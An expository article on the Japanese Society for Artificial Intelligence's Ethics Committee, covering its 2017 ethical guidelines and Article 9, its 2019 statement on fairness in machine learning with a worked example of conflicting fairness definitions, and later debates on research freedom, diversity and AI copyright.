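# The Ethics Committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence since its 2017 guidelines

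## The committee and its 2017 guidelines for researchers

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) is Japan's main learned society for AI research. Founded in 1986, it publishes a journal and holds an annual conference. In 2014 the society set up an Ethics Committee to deal with AI's effects on society. The committee wrote the Ethical Guidelines, which contain nine short articles, and the society's board approved them in February 2017. Eight of the articles concern the conduct of JSAI members, and the ninth concerns the conduct of AI itself.

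### Why the society wanted a committee

Yutaka Matsuo, a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo, chaired the committee from 2014. At an open discussion in May 2017, he said the society had founded the committee under its then president, Hitoshi Matsubara, as public attention to AI was growing. His account appears in *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論」* (2017), JSAI's detailed Japanese report of the meeting.

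In 2016 the committee had nine members. Five were AI researchers: Matsuo, Toyoaki Nishida, Koichi Hori, Hideaki Takeda and Hiromitsu Hattori. Nishida and Hori were former presidents of the society. The other four were Arisa Ema, who studies science and technology in society at the University of Tokyo; Satoshi Hase, a science fiction novelist; Katsue Nagakura, a science writer; and Makoto Shiono, a business consultant with a law degree. All nine took part in the 2017 meeting. Some people who submitted comments for the meeting wanted legal scholars and ethicists to join the committee's discussions too.

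Matsuo explained the motive in June 2016, in the JSAI slides *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* ("What is the JSAI Ethics Committee?"). He noted that nobody had a clear definition of AI and that forecasts of its progress varied widely, yet Japan was in the middle of an AI boom. He feared that people outside the AI community would soon publish something like "three laws of AI" without careful thought, modelled on the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws for fictional robots. He did not want the subject to become a tool of politics or marketing. To prevent that, the committee needed to speak publicly itself, and it chose to write a code for researchers and ask the public for their views on it.

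The committee's nine members wrote at the end of their joint article *人工知能と倫理* (2016) ("Artificial Intelligence and Ethics") that they had long wished for a simple set of three laws to rival Asimov's, but that the issues ranged too widely.

The committee settled on a code for researchers partly because its members could not agree on anything larger. Matsuo told the 2017 meeting that they had argued repeatedly over what "AI ethics" was, and could not even agree on what AI was. Their view of the risks also favored a code for researchers. The opening part of the joint article *人工知能と倫理* (Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues, 2016) reported that the experts on the committee mostly doubted that AI posed a risk by itself, since nobody then had a workable method for building a system that improves itself. They worried more about what people might do with the technology. Their examples included the Dallas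 police, who had killed a gunman in July 2016 with a bomb on a remote-controlled robot, and conversational software that wins a user's affection and then sells them things.

### From draft code to guidelines

The committee presented a draft on 6 June 2016, at an open discussion during the annual conference. According to JSAI's (2016) notices, the draft went online the next day, and by the end of June the committee had published replies to comments from the audience. JSAI's *人工知能研究者の倫理綱領(案)* (2016) ("Draft code of ethics for AI researchers") opens with a note that the text was not the society's official view.

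The philosopher Shun Tutiya was one of the panellists that day. In his slides, *「人工知能の倫理」?*, Tutiya (2016) argued that AI researchers were not yet entitled to talk about the ethics of AI, because they had not decided what they owed society for their results. They were also, in his view, only one small part of a society with AI in it. He thought a code would deal with both problems and show that researchers were not a cult. He sorted nine of the draft's ten articles into duties that any citizen has, such as obeying the law, and duties that belong to experts, such as warning of danger, and found overlaps between them. He also wanted a "meta-clause" under which members would follow the code and make others follow it.

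The committee then took comments from the public, ethics specialists and the society's editorial committee, and finished a new version in December. Matsuo (2017) gave this account when he announced the guidelines on 28 February 2017. At the May meeting, he added that the board had voted the text down once before approving it. Takeda said at the same meeting that the board's discussions had changed "should" to "endeavour to" to avoid creating obligations.

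In the final Japanese text, JSAI's *人工知能学会 倫理指針*, the committee merged several of the draft's articles and added two, on safety and on compliance by AI. It replaced an article on "enlightening" the public, under which researchers were to correct society's mistaken beliefs about AI, with one on dialogue and learning from society. It also dropped a list of forbidden grounds of discrimination, such as race, sex and disability, and a duty to remedy any harm that a researcher causes by accident. The English version, JSAI's *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, is stricter in places than the Japanese.

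| Point | Draft, June 2016 | Final Japanese text | English version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | All AI researchers and developers | JSAI members | JSAI members |
| Their commitment | They swear to obey | They try to act by it | They "shall undertake and comply" |
| Threats to human safety | They must remove them | They endeavour to remove them | They "need to eliminate" them |
| People who report misuse | They must suffer no disadvantage | Members endeavour to see that they suffer none | They shall suffer no loss |

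Takeda was describing the Japanese wording, so someone who reads only the English will think the guidelines are stricter than the code the board accepted. Some uses of "must" remained, however. Members must not harm others by infringing their information or property, and they must warn society of potential dangers.

### The nine articles

1. **Contribution to humanity.** Members work for peace, safety, welfare and the public interest, and respect human rights and cultural diversity.
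2. **Law.** They respect regulations, intellectual property and contracts, and do not use AI with the intention of harming anyone, directly or indirectly.
3. **Privacy.** They handle personal information properly and lawfully.
4. **Fairness.** They recognise that AI may bring inequality, take care not to discriminate when developing it, and try to let everyone use it on equal terms.
5. **Safety.** They keep safety, controllability and confidentiality in mind, and try to inform and caution users.
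6. **Integrity.** They make no false or unclear claims and explain the limits of their systems.
7. **Social responsibility.** They check the results of the AI they develop, warn of its dangers, and try to prevent misuse and protect people who report it.
8. **Dialogue and self-improvement.** They learn from society and keep developing their own skills.
9. **Compliance by AI.** AI must meet the same standard if it is to become a member of society.

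Matsuo said that the guidelines express "what is obvious", which is fair for most of the first eight articles. The Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ) has had a code for its members since 1996. *情報処理学会倫理綱領改訂案* (2022), IPSJ's proposal to revise that code, includes the original wording. Members were to respect other people's safety, property, privacy and intellectual property, keep improving their skills, and consider the risks of information technology for society. JSAI's text is more specific to AI where it deals with keeping systems under control and with the inequality they may cause.

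### Article 9

In the English version, AI must abide by the guidelines as members do "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". The Japanese version requires only that AI *be able to* comply, and a system can be able to follow a rule and still break it. In both versions, the article sets a condition for entry, but it does not make any AI a member of society or give an AI that meets the condition a right to join.

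The idea grew out of the committee's discussions about self-driving cars. In the 2016 article, the members had imagined an "artificial person", a legal status for AI alongside those of natural persons and corporations. They speculated that artificial persons might compete on safety as companies compete on profit.

Matsuo's case for the article, from his February statement and his remarks in May, comes down to five premises:

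1. AI should benefit society, and a rule for the people who make AI should carry over to the things they make, as in Asimov's stories. If an advanced AI built another AI, the second would have to comply as well.
2. Many people in Japan can easily picture AI as a member of society. They grew up with the cartoon robots Astro Boy and Doraemon, and in May Matsuo also cited the traditional belief in countless gods and Japan's large number of industrial robots.
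3. Lawmakers are already discussing the matter. Matsuo pointed to the debate in the European Union about legal personhood for robots. Tanaka (2017), in *欧米におけるAI・ロボティックスにかかる合意形成の動向*, lists a January 2017 report on civil law rules for robotics by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee.
4. If people come to see an AI as they see a person, it should keep the rules that people keep.
5. Readers will find the article strange and ask what it means for a machine to belong to society or to obey a code. Those questions will teach them about the technology and about ethics.

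The evidence for the cultural premise is weak. Factory robots show that Japanese manufacturers like automation, not that the public would accept a machine as a fellow member of society. The fourth premise depends on what it means to "abide" by a code. A database that deletes personal records on schedule conforms to privacy rules, but only because its programmers followed them; it does not understand privacy. If conforming is enough, much ordinary software already satisfies Article 3 and the requirement is trivial. If abiding means understanding a rule and acting on it for that reason, the requirement is very high. An AI would have to learn sincerely from society under Article 8, and Article 2 would apply to it only if it could have intentions. Matsuo agreed that no AI of this kind existed in 2017. He did not choose between the two readings because he wanted the public to debate them.

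At the May meeting, Hase said that an AI that cannot communicate or explain itself could hardly become a member of society, because it could not fulfil its responsibilities. He also thought the article might need rewriting if AI became more ethical than people.

Danit Gal asked who is responsible when an AI fails to comply. She was a guest from the IEEE, the international engineers' association, where she led outreach for its AI ethics initiative. Gal praised the guidelines for holding researchers and their technology to the same high standard, but she suspected a double standard, because people expect a machine to reason, act morally and explain itself as a person would, even though it cannot bear responsibility as a person does. She argued that if the committee meant to treat AI as a member of society, it also had to give AI duties and liability, which she did not think it had considered.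 She also asked how anyone could hold an AI to account for decisions that came from data and algorithms made by people.

Nishida, who had pushed for the article, answered that AI was starting to drive cars and trade assets. Giving it a social or corporate standing, Nishida argued, would let society use the social and legal wisdom that people have built up for dealing with each other. Hori added that the committee took no position on whether AI was equal to humans, since society as a whole should decide.

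Nishida's reply does not fully answer Gal's objection. A company can be held responsible for its wrongs because it has assets and directors, and Article 9 gives AI nothing comparable. The only consequence of failure is that the AI does not become a member of society, and the committee named nobody to decide this. Responsibility in a real case would therefore stay with the developers, whom Articles 5 and 7 already cover. Article 9 neither lets them blame the machine nor adds to their duties, so its value lies in the discussion it starts.

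### Research ethics, AI ethics and ethical AI

The May 2017 meeting took place on the 24th at the society's annual conference, in a hall in Aichi, and anyone could attend. About half of the audience were not JSAI members. Ema opened it with a scheme for sorting the many documents on AI and society that had appeared in the previous six months. JSAI's English report has her three definitions:

- **Research ethics** covers the social responsibility of researchers and scientific misconduct. It applies in every field.
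- **AI ethics** covers the principles and governance of AI development, together with the social, legal and economic effects of AI.
- **Ethical AI** is AI that itself acts ethically. Trying to build it raises questions about rights, autonomy and the relation between humans and machines.

She adapted the scheme from neuroethics, which separates the ethics of neuroscience from the neuroscience of ethics. She classed the JSAI guidelines as mostly research ethics, with Article 9 as a venture into ethical AI. Japanese government papers of the time dealt with AI ethics, as did two well-known foreign documents: the Asilomar AI Principles from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and the first version of the IEEE initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design*.

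| | JSAI guidelines | Asilomar AI Principles | *Ethically Aligned Design* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2017 | January 2017 | December 2016 |
| Size | 9 articles | 23 principles | 138 pages on 8 topics |
| Intended readers | JSAI members | Engineers, funders, lawyers and others | Engineers, funders, lawyers and others |
| Main category | Research ethics | AI ethics | AI ethics |
| Ethical AI | Article 9 | Some, including general AI | Some, including general AI |
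| Autonomous weapons | No provision | Discussed | Discussed |

The categories overlap more than the table suggests. Fairness and controllability, which are matters of AI ethics, appear in the JSAI text as duties of individual researchers. But Ema's scheme explains why the guidelines are so short. More than 150 people from law, philosophy, policy and business as well as engineering contributed to *Ethically Aligned Design*, according to *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* (Ema and Nagakura, 2017), a collection of comments on that document from workshops in Nagoya, Kyoto and Tokyo. One AI researcher at the workshops wanted norms for AI kept separate from norms for its developers, whereas Article 9 of the JSAI guidelines combines them.

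Audience comments in May were blunter. Some found the guidelines too difficult or thought they mixed up present and future AI. Others asked why the text did not discuss dual use, meaning technology with both civilian and military applications, and whether the committee had talked about the military at all.

Shiono said that Japan had almost no debate about autonomous weapons. Gal, who had worked on such systems during her military service in Israel, replied that it was easy to call for a ban but that some countries would carry on anyway. She asked the engineers whether they should build something just because they could. Satoshi Kurihara of the University of Electro-Communications said that engineers who can build a technology cannot say they will not build it, but that they must then do it properly. Hattori said that engineers would build what was technically possible and then look for better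 ways to use it. Takeda said he would build it too, but that Kurihara's view was probably an excuse, because nobody knows whether an invention will improve things. Hori refused to do military research, but he pointed out that even a program for shogi, or Japanese chess, could help to plan a battle. He thought the society could ask its members to imagine how others might misuse their work and try to prevent it.

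### Whom the guidelines bind

The guidelines apply to JSAI members, not to companies or researchers outside JSAI. They cover an AI system only if someone proposes to make it a member of society. They contain no means of enforcement, such as a complaints procedure, investigations or penalties. The closing lines provide only for the committee to meet when the text needs interpretation or revision, with the board's approval. Articles 2 and 3 require members to obey laws that the courts could already enforce before 2017.

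This was deliberate. Matsuo wrote in February that there was "no pressing plan" to check submitted papers or research projects against the guidelines. When Nagakura relayed a question in May about whether the text restricted members' research, Matsuo answered that of course it did not, and that JSAI was a free place. Nishida was less comfortable with this. He distinguished institutional constraints from those in a researcher's own mind, and thought a guideline with no constraint of any kind would not be quite right either.

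*Ethically Aligned Design* was not binding in itself, but Gal expected some of it to gain force through the technical standards that the IEEE was drafting alongside it. JSAI had no similar way to give its guidelines force. An AI researcher at one of Ema and Nagakura's workshops said that the society had taken on more responsibility by publishing guidelines, but would struggle to check compliance through its editorial committee. Another participant asked who would detect a breach and who would have the authority to investigate it.

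Matsuo wrote that the committee would review the guidelines if most members and most of the public wanted a working procedure. In May, Takeda suggested a possible procedure in which researchers who create a new technology would list its potential effects on society, including harmful ones, and assess the risks themselves.

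## The 2019 statement on fairness in machine learning

Article 4 of the guidelines told JSAI members to take care not to discriminate when developing AI. It did not explain how a machine comes to discriminate, or who should answer for it. The committee took up both questions on 10 December 2019 in a joint statement with two other research groups:

- the Machine Learning Systems Engineering group of the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology
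- the Information-Based Induction Sciences and Machine Learning group of the IEICE, Japan's institute of electronics, information and communication engineers.

Machine learning finds patterns in past examples and uses them to predict new cases. In the English version, *Statement on Machine Learning and Fairness* (2019), the groups claimed that machine learning is "nothing more than a tool to assist human decision making". They also claimed that researchers could make it serve fairness, and said they were working on this.

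### What led to the statement

The organisers gave a short history in their slides for a symposium the next month, *機械学習と公平性 議論の経過と声明の内容* (2020). It starts in March 2016, when Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after it posted offensive remarks. Amazon's hiring system comes next and is the only case the groups described in the statement itself.

Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that a team at Amazon began building programs in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. They marked down CVs containing the word "women's" (as in "women's chess club captain") and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon's engineers corrected for those terms but could not rule out that the programs would discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early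 2017.

The groups wrote that Amazon had noticed the bias and stopped using the system. Dastin reported that Amazon also gave up on it because it recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The case is good evidence that a program can learn bias from old CVs, but weaker evidence that any woman lost a job because of it.

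The last event came in November 2019, when an "AI researcher" (the quotation marks are the organisers') blamed machine learning for his own discriminatory remarks. They did not name him, but the date and the excuse match the case of Shohei Ohsawa, a project associate professor at the University of Tokyo who ran an AI company called Daisy. On 20 November he wrote on Twitter that Daisy did not hire Chinese people, according to Unseen Japan's *University of Tokyo Professor Criticized for Anti-Chinese Tweets*. He apologised ten days later. He attributed the policy to "overlearning" by an AI that had adapted too closely to limited data, The Japan Times (2020) reported. He had also claimed that AI could prove Chinese workers inferior, according to Shingetsu News Agency's *Anti-Chinese Techno-Racism in Japan* (2021). The university dismissed him on 15 January 2020.

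"Overlearning", which English-speaking researchers call overfitting, is a real fault in machine learning. It could explain a bad prediction about a group of workers, but not the decisions to sort applicants by nationality, trust the result and announce it as company policy.

### The tool argument

The groups reasoned that machine learning predicts the future from past examples, so a biased past can produce biased predictions. Because people decide whether and how to use it, anyone who wants the future to be fairer than the past must intervene. The English version says that people "may need to" intervene carefully, whereas the Japanese original, *機械学習と公平性に関する声明* (2019), says that they need to.

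The word "tool" suggests that a machine-learning system is neutral until someone uses it. Critics object that the system already contains values, because somebody has chosen its data and its objective, meaning the quantity it tries to predict or maximise. Two human rights organisations made a similar point about digital technology in general at the UN Human Rights Council in July 2020, agreeing with the UN's expert on racism that technology is "neither neutral nor objective" (IMADR, *Racial discrimination and digital technologies*, 2020).

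In the statement, the groups accepted that machine learning could make outcomes unfair without anyone intending it. They wrote that society determines what is fair, and that engineers, users and managers must all deal with the risks. By calling machine learning a tool, they put the responsibility on people and did not claim that the technology was neutral. But they did not discuss how the choice of objective can itself be unfair.

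Toshihiro Kamishima, of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, went further in his symposium slides, *機械学習と公平性* (2020). A trained model, he explained, divides cases by their features and pools the past results for similar cases, for instance by majority vote or by averaging. The user chooses what to predict and supplies the data, so the computer does nothing of its own accord. Kamishima then described several ways in which the result can become unfair:

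- In a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, web searches for names typical of African Americans brought up advertisements hinting at an arrest record more often than searches for European names. The advertising system had no data on race. It showed whichever text people were likeliest to click, and so picked up their prejudices.
- A bank that trains a model on its past loans knows who repaid among the people it accepted. It knows nothing about those it turned away, yet the model has to judge people like them too.
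- Many methods prefer simple rules and treat rare cases as noise. This usually makes predictions more accurate, but sometimes the rare cases matter.
- A medical system affecting about 100 million Americans was supposed to adjust treatment to the severity of a patient's illness. Severity is hard to measure, so the designers used medical spending instead. Spending depended on income, and through income on race, and the system favoured white patients over Black ones.

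The medical example largely supports the objection. The system's designers, not the doctors who used it, chose spending as its objective. Kamishima's "user", who picks the target and prepares the data, is the person who builds the model. A recruiter who buys a finished product does neither. People are still responsible, because people made each of these choices, but much of the responsibility lies with developers. Naonori Ueda of RIKEN, a national research institute, came to much the same view in *AIにおける公平性* (2023). He repeated that AI is only a tool, but added that people can introduce discrimination through data collection, design and operation.

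People defer to scores, which also weakens the claim that machine learning merely assists human decisions. Kamishima described an American defendant who had agreed to a plea deal for a one-year sentence. The judge saw the defendant's high score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, rejected the deal and imposed two years. After the program's developer testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, the judge reduced the sentence to eighteen months, which he would have given without the score. Kamishima thought the case showed the value of clearly recording what a system is for, because that record made the correction possible.

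### Does the statement contradict Article 9?

In the 2019 statement, the groups cited the guidelines as a moral foundation for JSAI members but did not mention Article 9, which treats AI as a possible member of society and so implies that it could be more than a tool.

They did, however, limit what they were talking about. A footnote explains that "artificial intelligence" can also refer to technology that nobody has invented yet, whereas the statement concerns only existing machine learning. In their slides, the organisers listed four things that people call AI:

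1. systems built on rules of thumb, such as expert systems
2. automatic machines, such as self-driving cars
3. systems that use machine learning, such as image and speech recognition
4. imaginary machines with human traits, including artificial general intelligence.

They thought that a useful discussion required narrowing the subject. In theory, this removes the contradiction, because the statement describes machine learning as it was in 2019, while Article 9 sets a condition for something that AI might become. A person can consistently hold that today's systems are tools and that some later system might be more than a tool.

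The two texts overlap in practice. Article 9 grew out of discussions about self-driving cars. The organisers' list puts self-driving cars and image recognition in separate categories, but a self-driving car needs image recognition to detect the road. The same car is therefore partly a tool under the statement and a possible quasi-member of society under Article 9. The committee did not say what would have to change for a system to stop being a mere tool. The footnote's boundary has moved since 2019, because machine learning has produced much more general systems than the classifiers the groups had in mind.

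Not everyone at the symposium accepted the distinction between machine learning and AI. Osamu Sakura of the University of Tokyo, in *社会の中の技術を考えるために* (2020), did not separate machine learning from AI or robots, because he thought they looked much the same to society. Hiroshi Maruyama of the company Preferred Networks, who presented the background to the statement, wanted researchers to insist on the distinction. In an essay written soon after the statement, *人工知能研究者として私たちがすべきこと* ("What we should do as AI researchers"), he asked who was to blame if a researcher said "AI" and a customer imagined a general intelligence. He answered the common objection that customers would not understand "machine learning" by saying that the word "AI" only makes them feel that they understand.

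Maruyama's advice is more useful when people are deciding who is to blame. An excuse like Ohsawa's depends on listeners imagining the AI as someone who made a mistake. Restated in terms of machine learning, it becomes an admission that a person trained a model on too little data and then acted on the output. In the same essay, Maruyama warned researchers against the opposite excuse, that technology always has a dark side and bears no responsibility itself.

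Whether AI can discriminate "in a morally bad way" remained an open philosophical question within JSAI. Haruka Maeda used COMPAS to ask it in a talk at the society's June 2020 conference, according to JSAI's (2020) programme.

### Why "fair" needs a definition

The groups pointed to work on measuring fairness to support their claim that research could serve it. They wrote that researchers find many versions of fairness when they express it mathematically. An illustration with invented numbers shows why the choice of version matters.

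Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. In group A, 50 are qualified, and in group B, 20 are. A system accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 10 | 16 |
| Total accepted | 50 | 32 |
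| Share of those accepted who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

The system is fair in the sense that a qualified person's chance of being accepted doesn't depend on their group, and neither does an unqualified person's. But it accepts half of group A and less than a third of group B, so it fails a test of equal acceptance rates. An employer can also be less confident in the people accepted from group B, only 50% of whom are qualified, compared with 80% of those accepted from group A.

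Reliability differs because the groups have different proportions of qualified people. The system is four times as likely to accept a qualified person as an unqualified one, so the ratio of qualified to unqualified people is four times as high among those accepted as in the whole group. That ratio rises from 1:1 to 4:1 in group A and from 1:4 to 1:1 in group B. For 80% of those accepted from group B to be qualified, with 16 qualified people still accepted, the system could accept only 4 of the 80 unqualified people, or 5%. An unqualified person in group A would then be four times as likely to be accepted as one in group B. If the employer instead raised the number accepted from group B to 50, at least 30 of them would be unqualified.

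Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that such definitions conflict in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Alexandra Chouldechova proved a version for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2016). If two groups differ in their share of qualified people, a system that accepts some qualified and some unqualified people from each group cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable acceptances across the groups. Yusuke Fukuya of Ritsumeikan University called this result the central problem of algorithmic fairness in *アルゴリズムの公平性について* (2023), though he rejected pessimistic responses to it.

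In the statement, the groups mentioned that fairness has various definitions but not that these definitions can conflict. Kamishima, however, told the symposium that some criteria are incompatible and that somebody has to choose between them. An employer can use mathematics to work out what it would give up with each choice, but not to decide which kind of unfairness is worse.

Removing sensitive information such as race from the data does not avoid the choice. If people of different races tend to live in different districts, a model can still infer race from addresses. Kamishima called this the red-lining effect. He said that to equalise acceptance rates, a system has to use the sensitive information to correct for it, which breaks the rule that decisions should ignore that information.

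He was still optimistic about fixing algorithms, and cited Mullainathan's 2019 argument that they are easier to correct than people. In an experiment with CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, 9.65% of CVs led to an interview when the name suggested one race and 6.45% when it suggested another. Gathering one piece of evidence about human decisions can take months, while a tester can quickly run an algorithm on many cases. Training does little to change biased people, but engineers can trace and correct the cause of an algorithm's bias.

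This works only for people who have access to the algorithm. Critics told Dastin that job applicants might never know an employer had used an algorithm, which would make it very hard to sue. Kamishima recommended "model cards", short documents that record a system's purpose, training data, test results and limits. The statement did not commit its signatories to publishing them.

### The symposium of January 2020

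The three groups held their symposium on 9 January 2020 at Hitotsubashi Hall in Tokyo. Entry was free, and over 300 people came, many of them from companies, according to Ema's report for JSAI. The programme lists 21 supporting bodies, including national research institutes, industry associations, the IEEE's ethics initiative, and learned societies for statistics, philosophy, social psychology, and law and economics. None of the 21 represented workers or minorities, the people most likely to be harmed by a biased system.

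Takeda, by then the committee's chair, opened by saying that misunderstandings about machine learning needed clearing up. Fuyuki Ishikawa of the software society said developers should ask whether they were creating the right things. Kamishima, Sakura and Ema then gave the three talks.

Sakura started from human evolution. He showed the audience four cards and asked which two they would turn over to check a rule. People usually fail when the rule concerns vowels and even numbers, but do much better when it concerns the legal age for drinking beer, although the logic is the same. He concluded that people think socially, in ways that help a community to run, and that AI would need to take account of this. But he doubted that copying people would always be useful. Drivers often do about 50 km/h where the limit is 40, and he wondered whether anyone would want a self-driving car to do the same.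 He advised dividing the work deliberately between people and machines, and for the time being leaving judgments about discrimination entirely to people, whom he considered better at them.

This is hard to reconcile with Kamishima's evidence about CVs. The example of the two groups shows that people have to decide which definition of fairness to use, but that does not mean they apply it more fairly than a well-tested program would.

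Ema, now the committee's vice-chair, compared AI principles from around the world in *AI公平性に対する研究者コミュニティの社会的責任* (2020). She pointed out that the values in them can conflict in practice, as when making a system fairer reduces its accuracy or protecting privacy reduces security. She also asked whether people should trade these values off against each other at all.

The public could send in comments before or during the event, and Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN put them to the three speakers. One question was about the meaning of fairness, equity and political correctness. The panel answered that fairness (*kōhei*) means the absence of bias, while equity (*kōsei*) involves a judgment about what is right. Kamishima's slides illustrate the difference with a ruler who hits everybody and is therefore fair but unjust. The panel added that age or sex may matter more than race in some countries, and that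 nobody should dismiss a form of discrimination just because it is legal. They suggested first checking whether the data and the model are fair.

The panel also said that researchers and companies building a particular service could emphasise either a fair process or fair results. It then discussed the trolley problem, in which someone must choose which people a runaway vehicle will hit, and said that some engineers regard any design that leads to such a choice as bad. The panel recommended combining ethics with law, technology and dialogue with society. Kamishima's slides, which recommend testing a system before release and monitoring it afterwards, offer more practical help to a company.

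Ema and Kamishima returned to the subject in July 2022, at a webinar for Japanese companies that the University of Tokyo held with the audit firm Deloitte Tohmatsu. According to the university's report, the speakers discussed how companies should govern projects that build AI systems, and whether companies needed to change the units in which they procure these systems.

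## Public debates on research freedom, diversity and creative work

The committee got a new chair in 2018, whose greeting JSAI posted on 6 August. By November 2019 the chair was Hideaki Takeda of the National Institute of Informatics, who had been one of the committee's nine members in 2016. Setting out his aims at a prize-giving that month, Takeda said he expected AI to affect society widely because it is a general-purpose technology that works close to people. He said researchers therefore had to think about its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) as well as their research. Matsuo's committee had tried to do this with a code, while Takeda's relied more on debates and on a prize for people who advanced the subject.

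### Is AI research free?

The committee asked whether AI research is free in a session at JSAI's annual conference on 4 June 2019. By then Japanese ministries, company alliances, the OECD and UNESCO were all discussing rules or principles for AI, and the committee wanted researchers to work out how to respond. JSAI's *【開催報告】2019年度人工知能学会全国大会企画セッション「AI研究に自由はあるか？」* (2019) describes the session.

Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN gave the main talk, followed by Masahiko Osawa of Keio University, Masaki Suwa of the research company OMRON SINIC X, Takako Yoshida of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, Ema, and Naoki Asakawa, an IT journalist on the committee. Takeda moderated.

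Matsuo said in 2017 that the guidelines did not restrict anyone's research. Little had changed by 2019 in what researchers were forbidden to do, but Ema described other forces that steer research: government policy, resistance from users, fields that prefer an older technology because it is reliable, and the trade war of the time. Asakawa added that the ethics debate had begun among researchers in 2014 and spread to lawyers, ethicists and companies, and that individual researchers and users now faced questions about their own work.

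Takeda asked the panel how to balance technical solutions against changes to social institutions. Suwa gave the best argument for institutions. Insurance works because people who do not know what will happen to them share the risk. If AI reduces that uncertainty, insurers may shut out the people who most need cover. A more accurate algorithm would make this worse, so society has to deal with it through institutions. Ema agreed that technology was not enough. She said companies knew that fairness mattered, but both they and society were structurally unfair.

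Nakagawa gave an example of what engineers could do. He said that in Japan, lawyers and ethicists worry about the trolley problem and engineers then try to build an AI that can solve it. He had heard that German engineers see their job as designing a traffic system in which the problem never arises. Even so, he thought technology alone could not settle the matter and people from many fields had to discuss it together.

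Osawa and Yoshida did not accept the division between technology and society. Yoshida said that people who design around the user do not treat the two separately. Osawa, whose stated goal is to build Doraemon, thought that research on how people interact with machines could advance both. He wants to turn machines from "tools" into "companions". Six months later, the committee signed a statement calling machine learning nothing more than a tool.

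JSAI did not report a yes-or-no answer to the question in the title. None of the speakers it quoted wanted society to leave researchers alone or proposed banning any research. They therefore avoided the hardest case, in which a researcher wants to do something that society does not want, whereas the 2017 panel had argued about weapons.

### Who is missing from the AI research community?

On 15 February 2021 the committee held an online symposium on diversity and inclusion. Ema connected it to the previous year's fairness symposium, saying that people who worry about unfair AI should also look at who develops it. The moderator, Yoji Kiyota, edited JSAI's journal and worked for the company LIFULL, according to his slides. The journal had published seven articles on diversity in September 2020, covering gender, nationality and the characters that designers give to AI agents.

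Takako Hashimoto of Chiba University of Commerce had chaired the IEEE's Women in Engineering committee, and brought the clearest figures. JSAI's English report gives them as follows:

| | Women | Men | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE members worldwide | 13.7% | 70% | The rest |
| IEEE members in Japan | 4% | Over 80% | 11.74% |

Excluding people whose gender is unknown, women made up about 16% of members worldwide and 5% in Japan. These figures cover many kinds of engineers and show a problem in Japanese engineering, but JSAI's report gives no figure for the members of JSAI itself, which held the meeting.

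The speakers traced the problem to different stages of a career. Takayuki Itoh of Ochanomizu University, a women's university, said that men usually make up 80–90% of an information science department, and that the prospect of spending years there can put women off applying. Many of his students wanted their first hackathon or programming contest to be women-only.

Mayumi Bono of the National Institute of Informatics spoke about the years after a doctorate, when researchers are on short contracts and many women want children. She had her first child during a five-year contract and put off a second until her job was more secure. Having the second took five years, including IVF, and she kept up her research throughout. Bono wanted more flexible working hours and easier ways to take part in research, which she thought would help everyone.

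Hashimoto said that women should apply for posts and awards, since few did. But Bono described meetings in which it was hard to interrupt a group of excited men, even when somebody asked for the minority's opinion. If she is right, getting more women to apply is only part of the solution, and the people already in those meetings also have to change how they behave.

For JSAI itself, Hashimoto proposed raising the share of women, people with disabilities and people from overseas to at least 30%. It is unclear from the report whether she meant each group or all of them together, and whether the target was for members or leaders. If women are 10–20% of the students in a field, a society that recruits graduates in proportion cannot reach 30% women among its members, but it could reach 30% on a small board much sooner. Women held nine of the 32 seats on the IEEE's board of directors, although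 they were a much smaller share of its members.

Takeda did not adopt the target. He said in closing that the committee needed to explore what it could do, and hoped that its award could one day be given for work on diversity and inclusion.

### What kind of AI does society want?

The Ethics Committee held a session at JSAI's 2021 annual conference, which took place online from 8 to 11 June (JSAI, *2022年定時社員総会（第37回）*, 2022). The session was titled "社会が望むAIのかたち" ("The form of AI that society wants"), with a subtitle about a sustainable AI society.

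In 2019 the committee had asked what researchers were free to do, but now it was asking what everybody else wanted from them. A learned society is badly placed to answer that by itself, because experts can suggest what people might want from AI, but finding out what they do want requires asking them. Hashimoto had warned in February that an organisation with little diversity produces biased opinions and lacks imagination.

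### Who owns work made with AI?

On 14 June 2022, at the next annual conference, the committee held a 100-minute panel on creativity and copyright. JSAI's *【開催告知】2022年度人工知能学会全国大会「AIによるクリエイティビティと著作権」* (2022) announced five speakers:

- Hitoshi Matsubara of the University of Tokyo, a former president of JSAI
- Satoshi Kurihara, by then at Keio University
- Masatoshi Hamanaka of RIKEN
- Youichiro Miyake of the games company Square Enix
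- Kensaku Fukui, a lawyer.

Takeda moderated again. The committee had already addressed the subject in 2020 with a session on AI works that "revive" the dead. JSAI gave the singer Hibari Misora and the cartoonist Osamu Tezuka as examples. In 2022 the committee listed no one as an illustrator, novelist or musician, although people in those professions had the most to lose.

Japan already had an unusually permissive rule on AI training. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since January 2019, lets anyone use a work without permission if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it nor to let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example, and it covers companies as well as universities. It does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

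In an invented case that illustrates the rule's scope, an illustrator called Aoki posts 300 drawings online. A company copies them, along with millions of other pictures, to train an image generator. A customer uses the generator to make a poster of a fox in a red scarf, and sells it.

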